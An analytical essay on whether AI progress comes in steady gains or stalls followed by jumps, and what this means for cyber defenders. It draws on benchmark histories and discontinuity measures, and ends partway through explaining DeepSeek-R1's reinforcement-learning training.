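# Is AI progress uneven? Stalls, sudden jumps and what they mean for defenders

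## What does it mean to say that AI progress is uneven?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. The frontier is the best performance that any system has reached by a given date. On some benchmarks the frontier rises steadily for years, while on others it stays flat for a long time and then jumps. Which pattern is typical matters to anyone who must guard against next year's AI systems, because they need some idea of how next year's progress will relate to that of the last few years.

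### The claim and its use

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes that defenders build AI agents that can attack computer systems, confine them to closed test environments and learn from what they find. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools and acts over many steps. The paper's main reason is economic. A tailored attack used to take months of skilled labour, but an agent can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so a few successes are enough to make a profit.

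Zhuo and colleagues accept that investment in AI may slow and capabilities may level off, in which case the worst attacks would never arrive. But they argue that existing systems already strain defences, and that AI progress has historically been "uneven rather than linear", with apparent stagnation giving way to rapid advances from new architectures, algorithms or systems. A security plan that counts on a stall could therefore fail suddenly, and defenders should prepare for stronger attackers before those attackers exist. Zhuo and colleagues cite only one work for the historical claim, Guo et al. (2025), the *Nature* paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

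The shape of progress matters because defences take time to put in place. Imagine a hospital group that needs eighteen months to replace its old servers. If attackers' tools improve along a steady curve, the group can work out roughly when the old servers will stop being safe and start replacing them eighteen months earlier. If the tools stand still for three years and then gain three years' worth of ability in a month, the group can't predict that date, and the flat stretch looks like a reason to put the work off. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, about a long-running dispute over how abruptly powerful AI will arrive, makes the point that with gradual exponential growth the danger becomes obvious before it becomes acute, and people have time to prepare.

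### Four things that can be uneven

"Progress" can mean research funding and attention, the discovery of new methods, scores on one benchmark, or capability across many tasks. One of these often changes without the others.

Computer chess is a clear case of performance rising steadily while money and attention swung widely. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, tracks the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which is based on games between programs on standard hardware. The rating rose regularly between 1984 and 2018. The only departure AI Impacts thought worth noting was in 2008, when about four years' worth of extra progress came at once, partly because the association had moved some programs to faster computers. Over the same period, funding for AI research as a whole fell sharply in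 the late 1980s, and the press took great interest in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

Higher spending can also produce a jump. One commenter on the LessWrong essay *misconceptions about continuous takeoff* guessed that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, succeeded because DeepMind had spent far more on the problem than anyone before it. The commenter had no data at hand, but the conjecture is reasonable. If it is right, the jump reflects earlier neglect of Go more than it reflects AI methods in general.

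New methods arrive one at a time, so their discovery is uneven almost by definition. Following what Zhuo and colleagues say about methods requires a few terms. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A network's architecture is how its parts connect and pass information along. An algorithm is a procedure, here usually the one that adjusts the numbers during training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks, a check scores each attempt, and the training algorithm shifts the system towards whatever scored well. Zhuo and colleagues think hacking suits this kind of training because an attempt to exploit a software flaw either works or fails.

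AI can improve smoothly even when discoveries come unevenly. A typical method brings slow gains at first, then quick ones, then few, which forms an S-shaped curve. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion observed that many such curves, none of them large, add up to a smooth slope.

The broadest evidence on capability across many tasks comes from ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings in which experienced workers judged the output of 41 language models on tasks from their own occupations. An output succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. The title names two possible patterns. In a crashing wave, success drops steeply as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in the model takes tasks of a certain length from almost certain failure to almost certain success. In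 a rising tide, success drops gently, and each improvement raises it for short and long tasks together. The data look like a rising tide, since acceptance fell by only about 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 60%, when tasks were ten times as long. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, frontier models went from roughly 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

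That is good evidence against sudden jumps in office work, but weaker evidence against them in hacking. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen out tasks on which a language model would save less than a tenth of the time, so the sample excludes the tasks where a first success would be surprising. They also note that METR, an evaluation organisation, had earlier found the steep curve that goes with waves when it measured software and research tasks. Zhuo and colleagues liken finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to software development, which makes hacking more like METR's tasks than like the average office job.

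Their own argument uses three of the four meanings in a few sentences. They answer an objection about investment, offer the discovery of methods as the mechanism, and draw a conclusion about what attackers will be able to do. Chess shows why evidence about investment cannot substitute for evidence about what attackers will be able to do.

A different kind of unevenness is the gap in performance between tasks at a single moment. According to Zhuo and colleagues, the best agents at the start of 2026 solved 55% of CyBench, a set of hacking-competition problems, and 12.5% of CVE-bench, which tests attacks on real web applications. This gap reflects how difficult the tasks are and can't be used to predict whether either score will change smoothly.

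### Flat stretches: stagnation and saturation

A frontier score can stop rising for reasons with opposite implications. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the benchmark's maximum.

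Stagnation, or a stall, is when the best score hardly rises even though it is still well below the benchmark's ceiling. Saturation is when the best scores have reached the ceiling, so the benchmark can no longer measure progress. A flat line at the ceiling is therefore not a stall. If every pupil in a class gets full marks on the same spelling test each week, they may still be learning a great deal, but the test would not show it.

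The ceiling is often hard to locate. Ott and colleagues point out that wrong labels in the test set can prevent even the best conceivable system from getting a perfect score. If the answer key is wrong on 40 of 1,000 questions, a flawless system scores about 96%, and once the best systems reach that score, they have no room left to improve on the test.

Accuracy must also flatten as it nears 100%, however fast the system improves. Suppose its error rate halves every year, from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Accuracy then rises by eight points, four, two and one, so progress seems to be slowing even though the error rate falls by the same proportion each year. For this reason, the blog post *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) withdraws an earlier claim that image recognition was slowing down, and adopts the logarithm of the error rate as its measure instead.

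Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction statistically in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. A benchmark has stagnated when its top models' scores are too close together to tell apart, and it is saturated when those scores also approach the ceiling. To measure how close the scores are, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap (the size of difference that chance alone would often produce) and call the result R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error.

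The index measures crowding well but barely measures how close scores are to the ceiling. For a benchmark of 400 questions, Akhtar and colleagues use an effective sample size of 20, the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86%, the index is about 0.86. If they score 30% and 26%, the index is higher, about 0.92, even though the best model leaves 70% of the questions unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent estimate of the ceiling and use the best observed score instead. They warn that crowding at a low level does not mean the task is solved. To tell whether a flat line is a stall, a reader still has to check how high the scores are.

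The difference matters because a stall can end. In conference slides on this work, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, as a case that "architectural breakthroughs" resolved. They use "architectural" loosely, since neither of the paper's own examples of what can revive a benchmark requires a new network design. The examples are reasoning models, whose ability comes largely from reinforcement learning, and models that use tools.

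### Measuring a jump in years

A jump is a gain in a short time that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted. To compare jumps in quantities as different as error rates and chess ratings, one needs a common unit, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses years. A discontinuity is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived ahead of time:

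discontinuity = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

In an example from AI Impacts, a quantity has been growing by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, it reaches 800. That increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100, and reserves "robust" for those that clearly break with a well-established trend.

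If the error rate on a hypothetical AI benchmark had been falling by one percentage point a year and then fell by ten points in a single year, that year would contain ten years' progress at the earlier rate. This would be a nine-year discontinuity.

The calculation is easy, but the analyst has to choose how to measure "the earlier rate". Suppose the same benchmark's history goes back to 2000, when the error rate was 60%. It fell by three points a year to 45% in 2005, then by one point a year to 40% in 2010, and dropped to 30% in 2011. The analyst can use 2005 to 2010 as the baseline, or 2000 to 2010. The analyst can also assume a linear trend, in which the error falls by the same number of points each year, or an exponential one, in which it falls by the same percentage each year.

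| Baseline | Linear trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | 10 years' progress; discontinuity of 9 years | 12.2 years' progress; discontinuity of 11.2 years |
| 2000–2010 | 5 years' progress; discontinuity of 4 years | 7.1 years' progress; discontinuity of 6.1 years |

The same ten-point drop gives four different results, and only one passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The drop looks bigger against the slow years just before it, so a short baseline that happens to cover a lull will exaggerate the jump that follows. An exponential trend also makes this jump look bigger, because the steps it projects shrink as the error falls. For a quantity that grows, the projected steps get larger, so an exponential trend makes the same jump look smaller.

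The size of a real jump depends just as much on the trend it is measured against. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size grew exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if it grew faster than exponentially. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest, mislabelled 16.4% of images, when no earlier entrant had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. The contest had run for only two years before that, too few to show which scale was right.

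AI Impacts uses judgement to make such choices. Its researchers assume a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly show something else, and they switch to a new, faster trend only after two surprising data points in a row.

Under the formula, a stall followed by a sudden jump can count as no discontinuity at all. Suppose an error rate has been falling by two points a year, sets no new record for five years and then drops by ten points at once. The drop equals five years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts intentionally excludes progress that only catches up with the old trend. That is sensible for a historian, but a defender who assumed the stall would last would still face five years of improvement at once. The absence of a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense therefore does not by itself make a stall safe to rely on.

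### Non-linear is not the same as uneven

Zhuo and colleagues contrast "uneven" with "linear", but steady exponential growth is neither. Suppose the length of the longest task an AI system can complete doubles every year, rising from one hour to 32 hours in five years. The first year adds one hour and the fifth adds 16. On an ordinary chart, this looks like slow progress followed by a sudden jump, but the growth rate is constant, so the points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

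If a series doubles every year, measuring it against a linear trend produces false jumps. The step from eight hours to sixteen appears to be 3.4 years of progress in one year, the step to thirty-two appears to be 4.3, and the next 5.2. Against an exponential trend, each step is exactly one year of progress, so there is no discontinuity.

Capabilities that double steadily can overwhelm a defence just as a sudden jump can, but a defender who has fitted the right curve can predict when that will happen. To justify the warning of "sudden capability jumps", we therefore need more than accelerating growth. We need cases in which AI rose well above the best trend line anyone could have drawn beforehand, or stalled for so long that people stopped believing in the trend.

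## When did AI research stall before 2020, and what ended each stall?

Historians of AI call a period when governments and companies lost faith in the field and cut its funding a "winter". The winters are the most famous stalls, but they are poor evidence about capability because nobody tracked performance over time on most of the tasks involved. It is easier to check whether performance stalled in speech recognition, image recognition, Go, protein structure prediction and chess, which all had a standard test or a regular contest.

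### The AI winters

Machine translation lost its funding first. By 1964, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded research on it for about a decade. In April of that year, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to assess the results. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text", and the committee expected none soon.

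ALPAC used "machine translation" to mean translation with no human help, not even an editor to correct the output, as Nelson (1967) explained in a news report for *Science*. A program whose drafts needed half as much correction each year would still have failed that standard every year, so we can't tell from the verdict whether the programs were improving. The committee also admitted that it could not assess how difficult or costly it was to correct the output, according to Pangeanic, a translation company.

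WordDisk's *ALPAC*, an online encyclopedia entry, attributes a dramatic cut in US funding for machine translation to the ALPAC committee. Pangeanic thinks people exaggerate its effect, and some work clearly continued. Nelson mentions projects at the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA, and Pangeanic adds one at Wayne State University. The US Air Force also used its own translation machine until 1970, when one running a newer program, SYSTRAN, replaced it. A series of advances ended the lull, starting with commercial systems built on hand-written rules, followed by statistical methods from about 1990 and neural networks in the 2010s.

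Neural network research went through a lull after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved that such a network cannot compute some simple functions. The standard example is "exclusive or", which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, then t can't be negative, because the output must be 0 when both inputs are 0. Either input alone must produce a 1, so a > t and b > t. Then a + b > 2t ≥ t, so the network outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, although the correct output is 0.

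An extra layer removes the problem. One unit in it detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit fires when the first is active and the second is not. Researchers lacked a good way to train the extra layer. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls this difficulty a "reverse salient", a military term for a stretch of front that lags behind the rest. The training method that caught on, after 1986, was back-propagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it.

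A new algorithm overcame a real technical limit here, so this winter fits Zhuo and colleagues' account best. But the limit doesn't fully explain why so many researchers left. According to a later article by Olazaran, the belief that neural networks had to be abandoned came from the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that uses explicit rules and symbols and was then becoming established as the legitimate way to do AI. Some researchers kept working on neural networks. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a layered network for recognising visual patterns and an ancestor of the networks that transformed image recognition thirty years later.

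In Britain the cuts followed a survey by James Lighthill, a Cambridge authority on fluid dynamics. The head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had commissioned it to help the council decide on grant requests. Lighthill's main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies with every step. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. If a chess player has 30 moves to choose from at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 810,000 sequences, and looking six ahead means examining 729 million.

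The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI along with comments from four other scientists. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to many authors but to no specific papers. McCarthy was a founder of AI research and hardly neutral, but the lack of specific papers is a real weakness in a survey that helped decide the field's future. British AI research shrank to a few universities. At one of them, Edinburgh, David Warren had written a fast compiler for Prolog, a logic-based programming language, by 1977.

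The collapse of the late 1980s was also commercial. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists, and many had bought special computers to run them. The rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases that their writers had not foreseen. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same software for less, and the market for the special machines collapsed. Capability probably did stall here, at least for this method, but no breakthrough revived it. The field moved to programs that learn from data, which had been improving all along. In 1989 a group at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* estimates that backgammon programs took about two decades to move through the range of human skill.

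### Speech recognition, 2010–2013

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of words it got wrong, left out or wrongly added, divided by the number of words spoken. According to the standard history, this rate fell through the 1990s, stayed flat for most of the 2000s and dropped again when deep neural networks arrived.

Speech recognisers of the 2000s combined two models. A hidden Markov model represented speech as a chain of hidden states, each standing for a piece of a sound, and a Gaussian mixture model (a sum of bell curves) estimated how well each short slice of the recording matched each state. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a deep neural network. On a standard set of recorded telephone calls,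 the word error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%.

Most of the parts were old. Researchers had put neural networks inside such recognisers by 1994, and the states were the "tied triphones" that conventional systems already used, which represent each sound in the context of its neighbours. The main changes were depth and scale. *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011) reports that the network had up to nine hidden layers, distinguished more than 9,000 states and learned from over 300 hours of speech. An earlier version of the method had already cut errors by 16%, which gave some warning.

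The drop from 27.4% to 18.5% overstates how far the frontier moved, because both figures come from recognisers that made a single pass over the recording and did not adapt to the speaker. A 2012 review by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups lists a conventional system that scored 18.6% on the same test, after training on 2,000 hours of speech and making several passes over each recording. The new recogniser was only a tenth of a point better, but it was simpler and used less than a sixth of the training data. The new method overtook the old within a few years, and Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the total reduction in errors against the conventional baseline at over 40%, "arguably the largest gain" that any single technology had brought to the field.

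The size of this jump in years depends on how fast the error rate was falling during the stall. If it was falling by 10% a year, the drop from 27.4% to 18.5% equals 3.7 years of progress. At 5% a year, the drop equals 7.7 years, and at 1% a year it equals 39. If the rate was not falling at all, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. We can't tell which case applies from the two 2011 figures, because they cover only the start and end of the jump and not the years before it.

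### Image recognition and AlexNet, 2012

ImageNet has a record of contest results. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, then used them to label a test set. Each program could make five guesses per image, because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

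*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives the results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Cut since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
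| 2013 | Clarifai (deep network) | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (deep network) | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet (deep network) | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet (deep network) | 2.25% | 37% over two years |

In the winning systems of 2010 and 2011, people designed the features, such as the directions of edges around a point in the image, and a fairly simple statistical classifier learned to use those features to tell categories apart. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, also learned the features, directly from the pixels.

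AlexNet combined a convolutional network, graphics processors (GPUs) and the ImageNet dataset. A convolutional network, a design with roots in the neocognitron, applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so a pattern learned in one corner can be recognised anywhere. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, and training that many took GPUs, chips made for video games that perform many similar calculations at once. It also took a dataset as large as ImageNet, because a network of that size memorises a small dataset and learns little that carries over to new pictures. The team added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

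Few people had expected this combination to work. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". Convolutional networks had also fallen out of fashion. No team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The flat period therefore reflects the methods that people chose to enter, and may be weak evidence of what a convolutional network could have scored in 2011.

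AI Impacts' three estimates of AlexNet's discontinuity come from measuring the contest's error rates on different scales. Between 2010 and 2011, the best error rate fell by 2.4 points. In 2012 it fell by 9.4 points, equal to 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves a discontinuity of 2.9 years. On a logarithmic scale, the 2012 step was 5.1 times as large as the one before it, which gives 4.1 years. Using the reciprocal of the error rate gives 5.7 years. The AlexNet team also submitted a version trained on extra images, which had an error rate of 15.3% and raises the logarithmic estimate to 4.9 years, still well short of the ten-year threshold.

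All of these numbers could easily have been different, because the trend has only two data points and so reflects a single year's improvement. The runner-up in 2012 scored 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so without AlexNet the contest would have recorded no progress that year. The trend would then have been 2.4 percentage points in two years. Measured by raw error rate, AlexNet was almost seven years ahead of that slower trend, instead of three.

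I think the last column of the table is more important than any of these estimates, or would have been to a planner in 2012. It shows that AlexNet's 36% cut was smaller than the cuts of 2014 and 2015. AlexNet's main effect was to start a period of much faster progress. Almost everyone changed method, and Russakovsky and colleagues record that 24 teams took part in 2013, more than in the three previous years together. By 2015 the best network made fewer errors than a trained person, whose error rate was about 5%. Expecting progress to return to its old pace after AlexNet would have been a far worse mistake than failing to foresee AlexNet itself.

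### Go, 2006–2016

In Go a player often has more than 200 legal moves, and it's hard to write down rules for judging who is ahead. Programs stayed weak until 2006, when Rémi Coulom and others introduced Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each move leads to a win. As it goes, it plays more of these games from the promising moves. This lets it judge a position without rules for what a good one looks like.

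Progress in Go did not stall in the years after 2006. AI Impacts, writing before AlphaGo, charted Go programs moving gradually through the range of human players and described them as not yet superhuman "but getting close". *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), the source of that chart, finds that improvements in chess programs, Go programs and the other areas of algorithm research it covers tend to be incremental, forming fairly smooth curves on a scale of years.

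DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of deep network. A policy network proposed moves to examine. It was trained first on expert games and then by reinforcement learning against versions of itself. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, which reduced the need to play every game out. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

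DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature* also reports a tournament in which AlphaGo, running on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, won 494 of 495 games against the strongest existing programs. The hardware used in play therefore can't be the whole explanation for its lead. The LessWrong commenter's guess that DeepMind had simply outspent everyone may still be partly right, because DeepMind had more staff and more money for training than the people behind the other programs, several of whom worked alone. Either way, Go programs were already improving and then suddenly improved much faster. A defender who had relied on steady progress in Go would have been as unprepared as one who had relied on a stall.

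### Protein structure, 2006–2020

Of all these cases, protein structure prediction comes closest to a long flat stretch followed by a jump. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested such predictions every two years on proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score, GDT, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions, averaged over four definitions of "close", from strict to loose.

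In the hardest category, which contains proteins with no known relative to copy from, the best team's median score stayed at about 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and a redesigned AlphaFold reached 87 in 2020. The 2020 version's median across all categories was 92.4.

Some of the technical change came before DeepMind. Amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to mutate together, so comparing the sequences of related proteins gives clues about which parts lie next to each other. Several groups were using this by 2016. The first AlphaFold trained a deep network to turn such clues into distances between pairs of amino acids. In 2018 it produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the best rival. The second AlphaFold replaced most of that design with one built around attention, the mechanism of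 the transformer, and trained the network to output the structure directly.

How surprising the 2020 result was depends on whether an observer expected the pace set by 2018 to continue. The median score barely moved in the decade before 2016, and at that rate the later gains would have taken decades. But the median rose about 19 points in the two years to 2018. At that faster pace, the further 28 points gained by 2020 would have taken 2.9 years instead of two, so they arrived just under a year early. These figures are rough because each contest uses new proteins and some sets are harder than others, but the stall had visibly ended by 2018, two years before the result that made headlines.

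### Chess as a test case

Chess is a useful comparison because people worked on it without a break. The first computer chess tournament, held in 1970, became an annual event that ran until 1994, through the British cuts and the fall of expert systems. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the leader's rating as 1631 when the Swedish rating list began in 1984. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts the leader at 3529 by 2019. The average gain is 54 Elo points a year, which gives each year's best program an expected score of about 58% against the previous year's best.

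The rise was steadier than in the other fields. In 2008 the average program on the list gained 120 points, partly because of faster computers and partly because of better software. Rating lists that had kept their old hardware also jumped, though by less. AI Impacts notes that a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time.

Neural networks had less effect on computer chess than on Go, and the rate of improvement in chess ratings hardly changed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and an independent program built on the same idea, Leela Chess Zero, soon joined the top group. By November 2024 Leela was rated 3582, only four points below Stockfish's 3586, according to Adrien (2024), who describes machine progress in chess as linear. Stockfish had adopted the useful part of the new method in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to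 judge positions, so Adrien overstates the contrast in presenting the two as completely different kinds of program.

The top rating has flattened in recent years. AI Impacts puts it at 3558 in July 2020, and it rose only 28 points over roughly the next four years, about half of what it used to gain in one year. This looks more like saturation than a stall, because the best programs now draw most of their games against each other, which leaves them little chance to raise their ratings.

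Progress in chess may be steadier because programmers had been trying everything for decades, so no powerful method went unused for long, whereas one went unused for years in image recognition. Progress also looks steadier when it is measured more often. The Swedish list draws on thousands of games and shows a year's gain as soon as it happens, while CASP shows two years' gains in one week.

### What the cases share, and why these cases

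Deep neural networks trained on large amounts of data were the main cause of the breakthroughs in speech, images, Go and protein structure. The four breakthroughs are closer to one advance that reached each field between 2010 and 2020, once the field had enough data and someone willing to try, so it's misleading to count them as four separate cases of a new method ending a stall. The transformer, introduced in 2017, belongs to the same line of work. In an estimate of how often breakthroughs on this scale occur, the decade therefore counts as one, or perhaps two.

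The methods were also public well before they produced a famous result. Neural networks had been used in speech recognisers for more than fifteen years, and convolutional networks had read digits since 1989. An observer who knew this could not have predicted the year of the jump, but could have seen that flat benchmark scores did not mean the field had run out of ideas.

In several of these cases, the stall was also followed by faster progress. This has happened outside AI too. According to AI Impacts, the record temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 discovery of a ceramic superconductor.

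These episodes support Zhuo and colleagues' historical claim less than their fame suggests. Scores for protein structure prediction stayed flat for a long time and then rose by a very large amount. Speech recognition may have followed the same pattern, although the best existing score moved little at first. Excluding AlexNet, ImageNet results had one slow year and one flat year, and Go had no stall in the decade before AlphaGo. The only collapse that can be demonstrated in the AI winters is in funding.

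We also know of these cases because they ended in success. People rarely write about a benchmark that rose slowly for ten years, and few remember a method like expert systems that stalled and never recovered. AI Impacts acknowledges the same problem in its own collection of technologies. Its researchers picked trends they thought might contain large discontinuities, so the frequency they found is at best a loose upper limit for similar trends.

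Selection bias can also affect collections that make progress look smooth. Grace found mostly incremental improvement, but AI Impacts notes that one problem in the study, a type of optimisation called mixed integer programming, had attracted notice only because performance on it had improved so much. AI Impacts also reports steeply diminishing gains in machine learning accuracy over recent decades, with faster recent progress on some vision tasks, but cautions that the findings stop at 2013. A fair count would have to start from a list of benchmarks chosen before anyone knew which would jump.

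## What does Guo et al. (2025) show?

Zhuo and colleagues support their historical claim with a reference that is easy to mistake for another paper. Zhuo's co-author Wenbo Guo also co-wrote a study of how advanced AI affects cybersecurity, but they cite that study under its first author, as Potter et al. (2025). Their reference list also includes an undated Guo et al., which describes an agent that audits code. The first author of the DeepSeek-R1 paper is Daya Guo of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

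Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain how they trained a language model to solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. They first described the work in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, and *Nature* published a revised version that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its long supplement has sections on background, discussion and related work, but none of them traces AI progress over time. The closest thing to a historical remark is the preprint's opening sentence, on language models "progressively diminishing the gap" to artificial general intelligence, which if anything describes steady progress.

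R1 is therefore at most an example of the pattern. It is a good example only if it followed a real stall and produced a real jump.

### Had AI stalled in 2024?

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. For several years, developers had improved their models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed and said there was no wall.

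OpenAI had already shown another way to make progress in September 2024, when it announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The usual test for such models is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with two fifteen-question papers each year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. On the 2024 papers, OpenAI's existing model GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1 scored 74.4%.

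The reports of a plateau therefore came two months after the result that seemed to end it. They concerned only one way of improving models, and progress from that method had slowed but not stopped. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and reported an AIME score of 36.7%, about four times GPT-4o's and half of o1's.

ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the visual puzzle benchmark, is a better candidate for a stall. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times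 as much computing power.

The rise looks less abrupt if the record includes programs built specially for the puzzles. These scored about 20% in a 2020 contest, 33% by the start of 2024 and 55.5% by the end of that year, though on a different set of hidden puzzles. The stall was mostly in general-purpose language models. OpenAI had also trained o3 on many of the benchmark's public practice puzzles, and the version it released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. Even so, a rise from 5% to 53% in about a year, after four years near zero, is the sort of episode that Zhuo and colleagues describe.

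R1 had no part in it. ARC Prize tested R1 on the same benchmark in January 2025, and it scored 15.8%.

### How the training works

Guo and colleagues began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained. They skipped the usual next step of training it on worked solutions written by people, because these often leave out the checking and the false starts, and a model that imitates them may never learn either. Instead, they applied reinforcement learning to the base model and called the result R1-Zero.

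Each training step goes as follows.

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A short template asks it to put its working in one marked section and its final answer in another.
2. A program scores every answer. A correct final answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the template. In mathematics the program compares the answer with a key, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Nothing checks whether the working makes sense.
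3. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage. If the 16 answers earn rewards r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) ÷ standard deviation(r₁, …, r₁₆)

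If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward, ignoring the template, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

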